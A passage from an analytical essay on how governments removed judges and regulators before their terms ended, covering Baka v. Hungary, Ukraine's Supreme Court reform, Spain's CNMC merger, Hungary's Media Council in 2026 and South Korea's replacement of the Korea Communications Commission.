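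The judges looked instead at the law as it stood before the removal, which had given court presidents access to a tribunal. If the provision removing an official could also count as the exclusion, a state could use it both to dismiss the official and to block a court challenge. The judges added that an exclusion must be compatible with the rule of law, which normally requires a law of general application, and they doubted that this legislation qualified. Hungary therefore failed the first condition. Because no court had reviewed Baka's removal or could have done so, the judges found a violation of Article 6 by 15 votes to 2.

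This prevents a large majority from avoiding judicial review in the most obvious way, by putting the removal in the constitution. It does not guarantee the official the post, because Article 6 requires only a hearing. A state that lets the official sue and wins the case has complied.

### How the judges inferred the motive

Baka also relied on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. In earlier cases the Strasbourg court had distinguished between measures that punish a judge's speech and measures that concern the judge's fitness for a post. It had ruled against Liechtenstein after the country's prince wrote to a court president that he would not reappoint him because of views the judge had expressed in a lecture. It had rejected a complaint from a president of Slovakia's Supreme Court because the proposal to dismiss him mainly concerned how he did his job. Baka's claim therefore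 depended on why Hungary had removed him. In Jóri's case, the EU's court had not needed to decide why Hungary had acted.

No Hungarian official had said that Baka lost his post because of his speeches. The European Court of Human Rights considered the events together and found enough initial evidence of a link between the speeches and his removal. It required Hungary to provide another explanation, because only the government knew its reasons and no Hungarian court had examined them. The bills contained little explanation beyond general references to the new constitution and the changes to the court system.

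Hungary argued that Baka's job had ceased to exist. It said his work had mostly been running the court system as president of the National Council of Justice, and the reform had separated that work from the Kúria. The Kúria had also gained new powers, notably to review local government regulations. The judges replied that the council presidency had been secondary to the presidency of the Supreme Court. They reasoned that if Baka had been fit to hold both posts, losing one did not make him unfit for the other. They did not think the new powers had fundamentally changed the institution, and concluded that his public criticism had prompted his removal.

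The inference that Baka was removed for his criticisms is weaker than the rejection of Hungary's explanation. The government pointed out that Baka had already made several of his criticisms when its allies promised to keep him. The version of the courts bill dated 17 November, two weeks after his speech in parliament, still left his term intact. But that version also hurts the government's case, because it already contained the division of tasks that supposedly made his departure necessary.

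After the judges found that Baka had been removed for his speech, Hungary had little left to justify the removal. It argued that it wanted to strengthen the judiciary's authority and impartiality, and that Baka should be compared with a political appointee. The court replied that removing a court president for a reason not listed in the law undermines judicial independence. Baka had commented on bills because his post required it, and he had not attacked colleagues or discussed pending cases. His removal must also have discouraged other judges from joining debates about legislation. The vote on Article 10 was again 15 to 2.

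### The two dissents

Judge Aleš Pejchal thought no court could review why members of parliament had voted as they did in a free election. In his view, Hungary was entitled to decide who could be president of its highest court. He also thought Baka had accepted the reform by taking a senior post at the Kúria.

Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek agreed that Hungary had interfered with judicial independence without justification, but he denied that it had violated Baka's human rights. He argued that secure tenure exists to protect people who need a fair trial and gives the judge no personal right to keep public power. He compared Baka's removal to a vote of no confidence, which removes ministers without violating their human rights. He also argued that freedom of expression means a person may choose whether to speak, whereas Baka had spoken as the head of a state institution and under a legal duty.

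Wojtyczek objected to how the majority had shifted the burden of proof. He warned that almost any constitutional reform that harmed an official who had criticised the government would now look like a punishment for speech, and that a state might find it impossible to prove otherwise. He thought parliament wanted people closer to its views in two key posts, and that Baka lost one of them because of what he might do in future.

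That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the majority's and is no better for judicial independence. It also reveals a gap in Article 10's protection. If a government closes a court to replace a president it distrusts, and that president has never criticised it in public, he or she has no speech on which to base a claim. Judge Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos, who voted with the majority, suggested filling the gap by reading Article 6 as giving judges themselves a right to independence, so that they would not have to prove the state had punished them for speaking. The majority did not adopt this reading.

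### Money, and a change Hungary had still to make

The European Court of Human Rights gave its judgment on 23 June 2016, a year and a day after Baka's term should have ended and halfway through Darák's nine-year term. Baka had claimed about €742,500 for lost salary and benefits, and Hungary accepted that he had lost €59,319 in salary. The court awarded him €70,000 for all his losses, including damage to his career and reputation, and €30,000 for costs.

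In July 2012, the Constitutional Court annulled the lower retirement age for judges, which Baka had opposed. A 2013 law let the judges who had been retired early return to ordinary judicial work with back pay, go on standby, or take a year's salary. They could recover a leading position, such as the presidency of a court, only if it was still vacant.

Hungary also has to prevent similar violations, under the supervision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. In March 2022, nearly six years after the judgment, the committee was still urging Hungary to let an independent court review any decision by parliament to remove a president of the Kúria. That change would matter most to Baka's successors. The committee also wanted Hungary to assess how its laws affected judges' freedom of expression.

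### The vice-president

Lajos Erményi lost his post as vice-president on the same day as Baka. His six-year term had begun on 15 November 2009, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Erményi v. Hungary* (2014). Erményi could complain to Hungary's Constitutional Court because a statute had ended his term, whereas the constitution itself had ended Baka's.

The Constitutional Court ruled against the vice-president in March 2013 by eight votes to seven. It had already accepted in earlier cases that restructuring an institution could justify ending a fixed term early. It now held that an important change in the institution's tasks could also justify this, because the new tasks might need someone with different experience. The Kúria had gained tasks and its president had a larger role, and the majority thought this also changed the work of the vice-president, who stood in for the president.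 The dissenting judges saw no real change in the vice-president's position.

A legislature could easily satisfy the majority's test. Parliament controls both the term and the tasks, so it can give a body a few new tasks and then cite them as the reason to replace its head. The Strasbourg court examined much the same changes in Baka's case and did not find them fundamental enough. The Strasbourg court's reading of the reform prevailed over the Constitutional Court's three years after Erményi lost.

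In November 2016 the European Court of Human Rights (2016) also decided Erményi's case in his favour. It found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life, so his claim did not depend on anything he had said in public. In a dissenting opinion published by the court, Judge Egidijus Kūris found it hard to accept that holding such a public post was a private matter, though he stressed that he was not defending the dismissal. Two years later, in *Denisov v. Ukraine*, the Strasbourg court narrowed the use of Article 8 in such cases. A Ukrainian court president had lost his presidency but remained a judge, and the Strasbourg court held that the effects on his private life were not serious enough for Article 8 to apply.

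Erményi died on 6 January 2015, before the judgment and ten months before his term would have ended, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *J.B. and Others v. Hungary*. The Committee of Ministers ended its supervision of his case with *Case of Erményi against Hungary* (2019).

### Ukraine's judges compete for their own court

Ukraine's reform affected all the judges of the Supreme Court of Ukraine, who held office for an indefinite period. On 2 June 2016 parliament amended the constitution's rules on the courts, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gumenyuk and Others v. Ukraine* (2019). The constitution now called the highest court simply the Supreme Court. A new act on the judiciary provided for the old court to close and for an open competition to fill the new one. Sitting judges could enter the competition but had no right to a seat. The new court started work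 in December 2017.

Eight of the old judges, who remained judges of a court that no longer heard cases, later complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Csúri (2021) explains in *ECtHR* that Ukraine had prevented them from working but had never formally dismissed them.

Ukraine's reformers had a stronger case than the Hungarian government. After the protests that drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in 2014, many Ukrainians regarded the courts as corrupt and obedient to whoever governed. Milder measures had failed. A 2014 law removed the presidents of the lower courts, but their fellow judges re-elected most of them. A competition for every seat would let honest judges return and keep the others out, without anyone having to prove bribery case by case in courts the public did not trust.

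The reform was also meant to reduce the court system from four levels to three. The new Supreme Court took over the work of three high specialised courts, for commercial, administrative, and civil and criminal cases, which had sat between the appeal courts and the old Supreme Court. The reform applied the same rule to every sitting judge and, unlike the Hungarian eligibility rule, did not single out one person. A council of lawyers, academics and activists advised on the candidates' integrity.

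### One institution under two names

The old court had challenged the reform in Ukraine's Constitutional Court, which ruled on 18 February 2020. It held that removing the word "Ukraine" from the old court's name had not created a different institution, since the constitution provided for one highest court both before and after the amendment. The change of name therefore gave parliament no ground to dismiss the old judges or make them compete for their seats, and they had to be allowed to continue as judges of the Supreme Court.

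The decision was based more on the court's place in the constitution than on its size and caseload. The Hungarian approach in Erményi's case was the opposite, because additional tasks were enough to justify ending a term. The Ukrainian approach protects judges better, because parliament can change a court's caseload by ordinary law but not its constitutional position. This approach is less useful to a regulator that the constitution does not mention.

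Reformers had some reason to distrust the decision, since judges were ruling on the tenure of other judges. Eight months later, the same Constitutional Court caused a public outcry by striking down much of the system that required officials to declare their assets. These reasons for distrust have little force against the Strasbourg judgment.

In *Case of Gumenyuk and Others v. Ukraine* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of Articles 6 and 8. The eight applicants had had no way to challenge what had happened to them. Csúri points out that only the Constitutional Court could repeal a statute, and individuals like them could not petition it. The ordinary courts could not set a statute aside as unconstitutional.

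Hungary had failed the first condition of the *Eskelinen* test, and Ukraine failed the second, which requires objective grounds for keeping a dispute out of court. The European Court of Human Rights held that states could not deny judges a hearing about their conditions of employment on the ground that senior public servants owe the state a special loyalty, an argument governments had often made. It reasoned that judges cannot uphold the rule of law if national law deprives them of its protection on matters that directly affect their independence.

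The Constitutional Court's decision did not solve the applicants' problem. The European Court of Human Rights criticised a "clear lack of coordination" in dealing with their situation over a considerable period, which it said had seriously undermined legal certainty. By the July 2021 judgment, they had been unable to hear cases for more than three and a half years. The court awarded them compensation for non-financial harm but dismissed their claim for financial losses.

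### Whether the old court's record justified the reform

Neither ruling found that the old Supreme Court was honest. The reformers may have been right about many of its judges and still have chosen an unlawful way to remove them. A competition compares candidates, so it may remove a judge who has done nothing wrong and keep a corrupt one who performs well. Removal for cause would have depended on each judge's own conduct.

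When the people responsible for removing judges for cause are compromised, a state can replace them and still examine each judge separately. This addresses the reformers' best argument, that removal for cause does not work in those circumstances. Albania created new vetting bodies that checked judges' assets, gave reasons for each decision and allowed an appeal to a separate chamber. In *Xhoxhaj v. Albania*, decided five months before the Ukrainian case, the Strasbourg court found no violation in the dismissal of a Constitutional Court judge under that system.

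Individual vetting is slow and expensive, and in Albania it left the highest courts short of judges for long periods. Ukraine filled a new court by competition in little more than a year, but it then had two sets of judges, each with a claim to sit on its highest court.

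## Regulators merged in Hungary and Spain

Hungary merged its broadcasting and telecoms regulators in 2010, more than a year before it ended the terms of András Jóri and András Baka. Spain combined eight regulators in 2013, and the president of its telecoms regulator and a colleague lost their posts more than three and a half years early. The Spanish dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had to decide whether a merger justifies removing officials before their terms end. Unlike Jóri and Baka, the two Spaniards later returned to office.

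### Hungary's media authority in 2010

Before 2010, the National Radio and Television Board (ORTT) licensed Hungarian broadcasters and supervised their programmes. Parties in parliament nominated its members. A separate National Communications Authority (NHH) regulated telephone and internet companies and managed radio frequencies. In the summer of 2010, soon after Fidesz and its ally won their two-thirds majority, parliament merged the two bodies into the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH). The ORTT's members lost their seats when the board closed, and the post of NHH president was also abolished.

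The merger itself was defensible, because the same cables and frequencies increasingly carried television, telephone calls and internet traffic. Britain had already put broadcasting and telecoms under one regulator, Ofcom, in 2003. But the case for a single authority does not explain how the majority filled the new posts.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán appointed Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, president of the NMHH for nine years. She also chaired its five-member Media Council, which decides on broadcasting licences and content. According to Alfahír's *Módosíthatják a Médiatörvényt, nem akarnak ellenzékit a Médiatanácsba* (2019), parliament also elected the Council's members for nine years, and the governing side had nominated them. Opposition parties had been able to name some of the ORTT's members. If they won the 2014 or 2018 election, they would still face a Council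 that Fidesz had chosen in 2010.

Dunja Mijatović, the OSCE's representative on freedom of the media, warned in December 2010 that Hungary's new media laws gave unusually broad powers to bodies led only by people the governing party supported. In early 2011, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Thomas Hammarberg, also criticised the regulators' lack of political independence.

The Council's nine-year term was due to end on 11 October 2019. That September, Alfahír reported, Fidesz blocked the procedure for choosing the next Council by nominating nobody. The Fidesz chair of the nominating committee blamed strict conditions and bureaucracy. The television channel RTL Klub suggested that Fidesz was delaying to keep the opposition out, since the old members could stay until parliament elected successors. A fixed term ends reliably on time only if the law also prevents a majority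 from prolonging it by failing to choose a replacement.

In its best-known licensing decision, the Council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a talk station critical of Orbán's government, because of breaches of reporting rules. The station lost its Budapest frequency in February 2021. Frank (2026) recalls in *Kapuőrcsere*, an opinion column, that the Council said it was applying the law, while its critics denied that it did so independently of politics. The merger mattered because it let one majority fill every seat at once, but it did not produce this decision by itself, since a separate broadcasting board with the same members could also have made it.

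### Spain combines eight regulators

Bernardo Lorenzo became president of Spain's telecoms regulator, the Comisión del Mercado de las Telecomunicaciones (CMT), and Xabier Ormaetxea joined its board, by separate decrees of 9 May 2011. Both had six-year terms. A law adopted that March to strengthen regulators' independence listed the ways a member could leave early: resignation, a conflict with another post, conviction for an intentional crime, permanent incapacity, and removal by the government for a serious breach of duty.

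The 2011 law also changed the size and make-up of regulators' boards, but gradually. Presidents already in office could finish their terms, and the government could appoint new board members only once fewer than six members with unexpired terms remained. Spain therefore had a recent example of reorganising a regulator without removing anyone early.

The conservative People's Party replaced the Socialist government at the end of 2011. In June 2013 parliament created the Comisión Nacional de los Mercados y la Competencia (CNMC) to replace the authorities for competition, energy, telecoms, post, railways, gambling, airport charges and audiovisual media. The law's preamble cited economies of scale and a consistent approach to all network industries. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, in *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities*, add that Spain wanted to cut spending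 during austerity. They point out that Estonia and the Netherlands had set up similar multisector regulators.

The government appointed the CNMC's president and board on 9 September 2013, and the new authority began work on 7 October. On 11 October the government dismissed Lorenzo and Ormaetxea by decree, with effect from 7 October. The 2013 law protected the CNMC's members against dismissal in essentially the same way as the 2011 law had protected the two men, but it had no transitional provision for the old boards.

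Members of the other boards also lost their posts early, but only Lorenzo and Ormaetxea went to court, according to Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich. Only one of the five people in the CNMC's competition chamber came from the old competition authority. Spanish media claimed that the government had chosen the new members for their politics rather than their expertise.

### The EU court's judgment of 2016

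The two men argued before Spain's Supreme Court that the law listed every permitted ground for removal and that none applied to them. They complained that the government had held no disciplinary procedure and given no reasons. They also objected to the backdating of the decrees, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai*. In July 2015 the Supreme Court asked the EU's court how to interpret the Framework Directive, the EU's main law on telecoms regulation at the time. Since 2009 the directive had allowed states to dismiss the head or board members of a telecoms regulator only if they no longer met the conditions for the job set in advance in national law.

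The Court answered on 19 October 2016 (Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea, *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016*, 2016). It first held that Spain could give telecoms regulation to an authority that also supervised railways and power companies, because the directive lets each state choose its telecoms regulator. Under paragraph 36, the merged authority must be competent, independent, impartial and transparent, and anyone affected by its decisions must have an effective appeal. The Court left the final check to the Spanish judges but noted that the 2013 law appeared to meet these conditions.

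Neither man was dismissed on any of the grounds in the 2011 law. The reform had ended their terms, without the kind of transitional measures Spain had used two years earlier. In paragraph 43 the Court concluded that the dismissals did not satisfy the directive, because they were unrelated to whether the men still met the conditions for their posts.

The Court held in paragraph 47 that Spain's freedom to organise its regulators did not justify removing board members early. If a reorganisation alone could immediately end a member's term, people could reasonably doubt the regulator's neutrality, even if only one member faced that risk. Telecoms regulators control prices, settle disputes between companies and have wide discretion in deciding when a market needs regulation. A board member deciding how much a powerful phone company may charge its competitors should not have to worry that the government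 will merge the regulator if it dislikes the decision.

Under paragraphs 50 and 51, a state may merge regulators while terms are still running, but it must adopt rules guaranteeing that any early dismissal does not harm the independence and impartiality of the people concerned. Spain had no such rules, so the directive prohibited removing the two men merely because of the merger.

The Court did not specify which rules would be enough. Its adviser, Advocate General Yves Bot, thought Spain could have complied by letting the presidents finish their terms and replacing board members gradually, as the 2011 law had provided. Complying is harder when the merged body has room for only some of the old members. A state could, for example, give the available seats to those with the longest time left to serve. The government would then have no say in who left, which would remove much of the threat to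 independence, but it is unclear whether the Court would accept this rule. Compensation looks like a weaker safeguard, and Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich thought money would not repair the breach of independence.

### How the reasoning differs from Jóri's case

The Spanish judges had asked whether the 2014 ruling on Jóri's removal also applied to telecoms regulators. Bot saw no reason to treat them differently from data protection authorities. The Court reached a similar result for different reasons.

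In the Hungarian case the Court could rely only on the words "complete independence", so it derived the right to a full term from the danger of prior compliance. In the Spanish case it could start from the Framework Directive's explicit rule on dismissal and did not need that argument.

This makes the Spanish ruling easier to apply to telecoms but harder to extend to other fields, because a regulator whose governing EU law does not mention dismissal cannot rely on the ruling as directly. Spain merged its competition authority into the CNMC on the same day as the CMT, but in early 2017 EU legislation still had no dismissal rule for competition authorities. The EU adopted a directive containing one in December 2018.

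The Spanish ruling also gives states more freedom than the Hungarian one. Hungary had to let Jóri serve his full term unless a ground already in its law applied, but under the Spanish ruling, a reform may end some terms early if adequate guarantees exist. The rulings may differ because Jóri could easily have led a successor that did the same work, whereas eight presidents could not all lead the CNMC after the merger. But a government that wants to remove a regulator now has a reason to choose a merger and to test how weak the guarantees can be.

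### Two seats at the new regulator

Three months later, Spain's Supreme Court applied the ruling in its *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017* (2017), which annulled both decrees and ordered the state to restore Lorenzo and Ormaetxea as members of Spain's telecoms regulator. The state also had to pay their salaries, with interest, from their removal until their return. Compensation could replace reinstatement only if the court found reinstatement legally or practically impossible.

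The CMT had been abolished more than three years earlier, so the order referred to the body that regulates telecoms in Spain, which was now the CNMC. It required the state to restore Lorenzo as a member, not as president, so it did not threaten the position of the CNMC's president. Lorenzo's and Ormaetxea's original terms would have ended that May, less than four months after the judgment.

In September 2017 the terms of three CNMC members came up for renewal, and the government proposed Lorenzo and Ormaetxea for seats, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2017). The government appointed Lorenzo on 22 September (BOE, *Real Decreto 867/2017, de 22 de septiembre*, 2017). CNMC (2017) announced that by 28 September both men had taken office and joined the chamber that supervises regulated industries.

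Nobody had to leave early to make room for them. In Jóri's case, Hungary had argued that reinstating him would mean cutting short his successor's term. That is an obstacle when one person leads an authority. But a board whose members' terms end on different dates regularly has vacancies, so a court that orders reinstatement may only need to wait for the next one.

The order could not undo nearly four years of telecoms decisions by people the government had chosen to replace Lorenzo and Ormaetxea. Lorenzo did benefit from the delay in one respect, because he received a new term instead of the last few months of his old one. He left only in January 2025, when the government ended his membership because his term had expired, according to BOE's *Real Decreto 60/2025, de 28 de enero* (2025).

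### Article 7 of the Electronic Communications Code

The European Electronic Communications Code replaced the Framework Directive and now governs telecoms regulators in the EU. Article 7 of the Code, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), requires states to appoint a regulator's head or board members on merit, through an open and transparent procedure, for at least three years. States may dismiss them during their term only if they no longer meet the conditions for doing the job "which are laid down in national law before their appointment".

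The last three words are stricter than the 2009 text, which required only that national law set the conditions "in advance". A legislature can no longer argue that a condition added during someone's term was set early enough to justify dismissing them.

Article 7 also requires the state to announce a dismissal when it happens and give the person a statement of reasons, which it must publish if the person asks. A court must be able to review both the facts and the law. Baka had no such review, because Hungary had put his removal in the constitution.

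Article 7, like the GDPR's rules on data protection supervisors, does not mention mergers. The Spanish judgment therefore still matters, because it interpreted a very similar dismissal rule in a merger case. Together, the article and the judgment give a telecoms regulator fairly strong protection, although a government could still dispute what counts as an adequate guarantee.

### Efficiency and the old boards

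Spain had the stronger efficiency case for a merger, at least in theory. Eight authorities could share offices, computer systems and support staff, and regulators of electricity, gas and telecoms networks face similar questions about what network owners may charge. Hungary merged only two bodies, so it had less duplication to remove, but broadcasting and telecoms overlap more than, for example, gambling and railways.

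All of these savings were possible without removing every incumbent at once. Spain could reasonably argue that some members had to leave, since a board that included everyone from the eight old ones would have been too large to work well. But parliament could have reserved some of the CNMC's ten seats for people with unexpired terms. Hungary could have kept some ORTT members on the Media Council until their terms ended, which would also have left the opposition with a voice in licensing.

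Other parts of the Spanish reform had little to do with economies of scale. The power to set charges for electricity transmission and distribution moved from the old energy regulator to the government. In September 2016 the European Commission formally asked Spain to correct its energy rules and wanted the CNMC to set those charges. By then the People's Party and the smaller Ciudadanos had agreed to divide the CNMC into separate bodies for competition and regulated markets, according to Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich. The People's Party was willing to reverse much of the merger it had carried out three years earlier, though the CNMC still existed in 2025.

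### Hungary clears the Media Council in 2026

After Péter Magyar's Tisza party won its own two-thirds majority in April 2026, it faced a media regulator, NMHH, that Fidesz had filled with its appointees. András Koltay had begun a nine-year term as NMHH's president in 2021 and also chaired the Media Council. His full term would have run until 2030.

On 23 June parliament passed a media law by 145 votes to 39. It merged two public media organisations into a new broadcasting company and made the national news agency separate again, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*. The law also ended the terms of Koltay and the other Media Council members on 27 June, the day after its publication, according to hirado.hu's *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása* (2026). The new majority thus removed the members without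 abolishing the Council, which kept its name.

The responsible minister, Zoltán Tarr, said public media had spent 15 years keeping Fidesz in power, according to Topky's *Strana Tisza chce vrátiť verejnoprávne médiá maďarskej verejnosti*. Tisza could make a similar argument about the Media Council, since Koltay's full term as chair would have lasted through most of the new parliament. Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) acknowledged that the independence of public media was a long-standing problem, but asked whether such a fast reform would bring real change or another chapter in Hungary's "media war".

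Koltay was still president of NMHH itself. On 1 July Magyar announced on Facebook that Koltay was losing that post too, on Magyar's proposal. He gave no reasons in the post, according to Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter egy Facebook-posztban közölte* (2026). Molnár (2026), in *Magyar Péter javaslatára felmentik az NMHH elnökét*, criticised several of the authority's decisions under Orbán and noted that in May Koltay had signed a petition to save the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college.

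NMHH regulates telecoms as well as media, so Article 7 of the Code applies to its president, Koltay. If dismissed, he is entitled to a statement of reasons and court review. Signing a petition or making unpopular decisions would justify his dismissal only if it meant that he no longer met a condition set in Hungarian law before his appointment in 2021. The EU's directive on audiovisual media gives members of the Media Council similar protection, including limits on the grounds for dismissal.

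The new government has not treated every Fidesz appointee this way. Attila Péterfalvi still led the data protection authority in November, helped by the EU court's ruling on Jóri's removal. The Media Council's members had no such ruling about their own institution.

### A new council with two empty seats

The new law gives the opposition more influence over nominations than it had in 2010. The governing party's parliamentary group proposes three of the Media Council's seven members and the opposition groups propose another three, according to HVG's *Elmondta a Tisza, miért maradt ki a MÚOSZ* (2026). A committee of three government and two opposition MPs runs an open competition for president, with media industry bodies taking part. The national association of journalists complained that it was excluded. Tisza replied that the law admitted only organisations that had held a co-regulation contract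 with NMHH for at least two years.

Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, wrote that many details of the draft law followed European practice but some of its rules were open to abuse. The first elections to the Media Council exposed such a weakness. Candidates need votes from two thirds of the MPs present, and Tisza has enough seats to elect or reject anyone by itself.

On 22 September parliament elected Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer, as the Council's president for five years. It also elected Tisza's three nominees and one from Mi Hazánk, a far-right opposition party, but rejected those of Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally, KDNP. A parliamentary committee had supported all the nominees the day before, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották a médiatanács elnökét és négy tagját* (2026). Mi Hazánk's leader said Magyar had told Tisza's members at the last minute to vote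 against the two rejected nominees. KDNP said nothing like this had happened since the end of communism, Infostart's *Megalakult a médiatanács, de nem választották meg az összes tagot* (2026) reported.

On 13 October, Parliament again rejected the two candidates proposed by Fidesz and KDNP, by 131 votes to 52 and 127 to 53, according to Infostart's *Lezajlott a szavazás a Médiatanács tagjairól, a Fidesz és a KDNP kivonult* (2026). That left the Council with five of its seven members, and the speaker told the two parties to nominate other people. A right to nominate gives an opposition little protection if the majority can keep rejecting its candidates.

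The members' terms last four years but end sooner if a new parliament forms first. The next majority can therefore choose new members without closing the Council or cutting anyone's term short. This gives that majority less reason to abolish and recreate the Council, but it also means that members no longer outlast the parliament that elected them. Polyák's term is not tied to parliament's and runs until September 2031, more than a year after the next election is due.

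## South Korea's broadcasting regulator replaced in 2025

On 27 September 2025, South Korea's National Assembly voted to abolish a media regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), and replace it with a Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission. Hungary's parliament, by contrast, kept the Media Council when it removed the council's members in June 2026. The vote in South Korea's 300-seat Assembly was 176 to 1, nearly unanimous because few opposition members took part. The law came into force on 1 October, and the KCC's chair, Lee Jin-sook, lost her post that day, although her term should have run until August 2026.

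### The power over public broadcasters

The KCC, founded in 2008, licensed broadcasters and regulated how phone and internet companies treated their customers. Politicians cared most about its role in choosing who ran the public broadcasters. Its founding law, the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (translated by the research institute KLRI), gave it the power to recommend the directors of KBS, the national broadcaster, and to appoint the chief executive and directors of EBS, the educational broadcaster. The KCC also appointed the nine directors of the Foundation for Broadcast Culture, which is the largest shareholder of MBC, another major broadcaster. Those directors can appoint and dismiss MBC's president. A party that controlled the KCC could therefore influence who ran three national broadcasters.

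The Act gave the government of the day three of the KCC's five seats. The president chose two members, including the chair, and the Assembly recommended one from the president's party and two from the other parties. Members served three years and could lose office early only for long illness, disqualification, a breach of their legal duties or improper gain. A member who filled a vacancy served only the rest of the predecessor's term, which would explain why Lee's term was so short.

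President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, appointed Lee on 31 July 2024. The same day, she and her vice-chair, Kim Tae-kyu, who were the KCC's only members, chose six of the MBC foundation's nine directors and recommended seven for KBS, according to 오마이뉴스's *헌재, 이진숙 탄핵 기각...재판관 절반은 "2인 체제 중대 법률 위반"*. The Assembly, where the opposition Democratic Party had a majority, impeached Lee two days later, mainly because the KCC had taken such decisions with only two members. On 23 January 2025 the Constitutional Court split four to four, two votes short of the six needed to remove her, and she went back to work.

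The Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, which gave his party control of both the government and the legislature. Lee Jin-sook, whom the party had accused of trying to control broadcasting, accused his government of planning to turn the public broadcasters into allies of a media union.

### The majority's reasons and Lee's reply

The majority had a good argument that the KCC no longer worked. The three seats that depended on the Assembly's recommendation were empty. Kim Hyun, who led the Democratic Party's members on the responsible committee, blamed the president for repeatedly failing to appoint the opposition's nominees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jin-sook, Chair of the Korea Communications Commission, Faces Tasks Including AI*. The founding law required a majority of the members in office to agree but set no minimum attendance, so two members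 could still make decisions.

Courts repeatedly blocked those decisions. The Seoul Administrative Court suspended the MBC foundation appointments until it ruled on a lawsuit challenging them, and in October 2024 it cancelled a fine that the KCC had imposed on MBC. The court reasoned that letting two members settle important matters could undermine the purpose of the Act. During Lee's suspension the KCC could not decide anything, and an official complained that it had been unable to impose even a 100-won fine (less than ten US cents). Licence renewals for 146 stations were pending when she returned.

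The new law also moved responsibilities for pay television from the science ministry to the commission and enlarged the commission from five members to seven. President Lee Jae-myung had promised a wider reform of media policy, and his planning committee announced the start of that work in July 2025. Financial News' *National Planning Committee Signals Media Policy Restructuring... Disagreements on Broadcasting Commission Reorganization* (2025) reported that the committee was still divided over what to do with the KCC.

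Lee rejected this, saying the new law was "no different from the Korea Communications Commission Act except for its name" and calling it "legislation targeting me", according to Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Passes Bill to Abolish Korea Communications Commission*. Others also dismissed the changes as largely superficial, according to MEA Tech Watch's *South Korea to Abolish KCC, Launch BMTC Amid Fierce Criticism* (2025).

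### The duties before and after

| | Korea Communications Commission | New commission |
|---|---|---|
| Boards of public broadcasters | Recommended KBS directors; appointed directors of the MBC foundation and EBS | Writes rules on who may nominate directors; has cancelled an MBC foundation appointment |
| Terrestrial broadcasting licences | Granted and renewed them | Renews them |
| Cable licences | Gave prior consent to the science ministry's decisions | Renews them itself |
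| Phone companies and their customers | Supervised them | Supervises them |
| Seats | Five, all full-time | Seven, three of them full-time |
| Votes needed | A majority of the members in office | A majority of those present, with at least four attending |

Lee exaggerated, because the commission did gain a task, two seats and a minimum attendance requirement. But the task was only partly new. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Grants Reauthorization* shows that the science ministry needed the KCC's prior consent to renew cable licences in 2022. The reform gave the KCC's successor the rest of that decision, along with everything else the KCC had done. The EU court's reasoning about identical tasks in András Jóri's case would therefore favour Lee, although it has no force in South Korea.

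The minimum attendance requirement best addresses the majority's main complaint, because it prevents two people from choosing a broadcaster's board. The Assembly could have added it to the old Act with a short amendment. That would also have made Lee much less powerful, because she could not have decided anything until at least three other members joined her.

The president and the Assembly could also have ended the deadlock by filling the empty seats, but under the old formula the new government would have held at most two of the five. Lee would have kept the chair, and the other parties were entitled to two seats, so together they could have outvoted the government's nominees until August 2026. This gave the majority a strong political reason, though not an organisational one, to replace the commission rather than fill its seats.

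### "Political appointees are excluded"

Article 4 of the law's supplementary provisions moved the KCC's employees to the new commission but excluded political appointees (quoted in 허, 2025, *헌재, 이진숙 ‘방미통위’ 헌법소원 정식 재판 회부*).

The exclusion could remove two commissioners at most, though it sounds like a general rule about a class of officials. The old Act classed the KCC's members as political appointees and its staff as ordinary civil servants, so the exclusion applied only to the members, and the KCC never had more than two of them in Lee's time.

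Without those words in the clause on staff, Lee would have had a claim to move with her staff and serve until August 2026. The pay-television duties, the extra seats and the minimum attendance could still have taken effect on the same day. The clause therefore had the effect of dismissing her, although it did not name her or contain any accusation against her.

There is some case for treating commissioners differently from staff. An employee has a career in the civil service, whereas a commissioner holds one seat in a body that had now closed. The new commission also had a different number of seats, which the president and the parties had to divide again. But the old Act protected commissioners' terms from politicians, so ending those terms because the commissioners were political appointees defeated the purpose of that protection. Lee similarly said there was no rational basis for removing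 only the political appointees.

The same law turned the chair of a separate body that reviews broadcast and online content from a private citizen into a political appointee, according to ZDNet Korea's *고광헌 방미심위 위원장 후보 인사청문보고서 채택* (2026). Lee objected that this exposed the chair to parliamentary hearings and impeachment. The new status also means that if a future majority closed the review body and copied the wording of Article 4, the chair would lose office while the staff stayed.

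### Four days to go to court

The day after the vote, Lee said she would seek an injunction if the cabinet approved the law. It was in force three days later, which left her little time to stop it.

Lee argued in her constitutional petition that Article 4 had cut short a guaranteed term and so violated her rights to equality, to the pursuit of happiness and to hold public office. She also asked the Constitutional Court to suspend the law. Three judges checked on 13 October whether the petition met the formal requirements, and the case went to the full bench of nine on 15 October, according to *Lee Jin-sook’s Constitutional Petition Against ‘KMCC Establishment Act’ to Be Formally Reviewed* (Choi, 2025).

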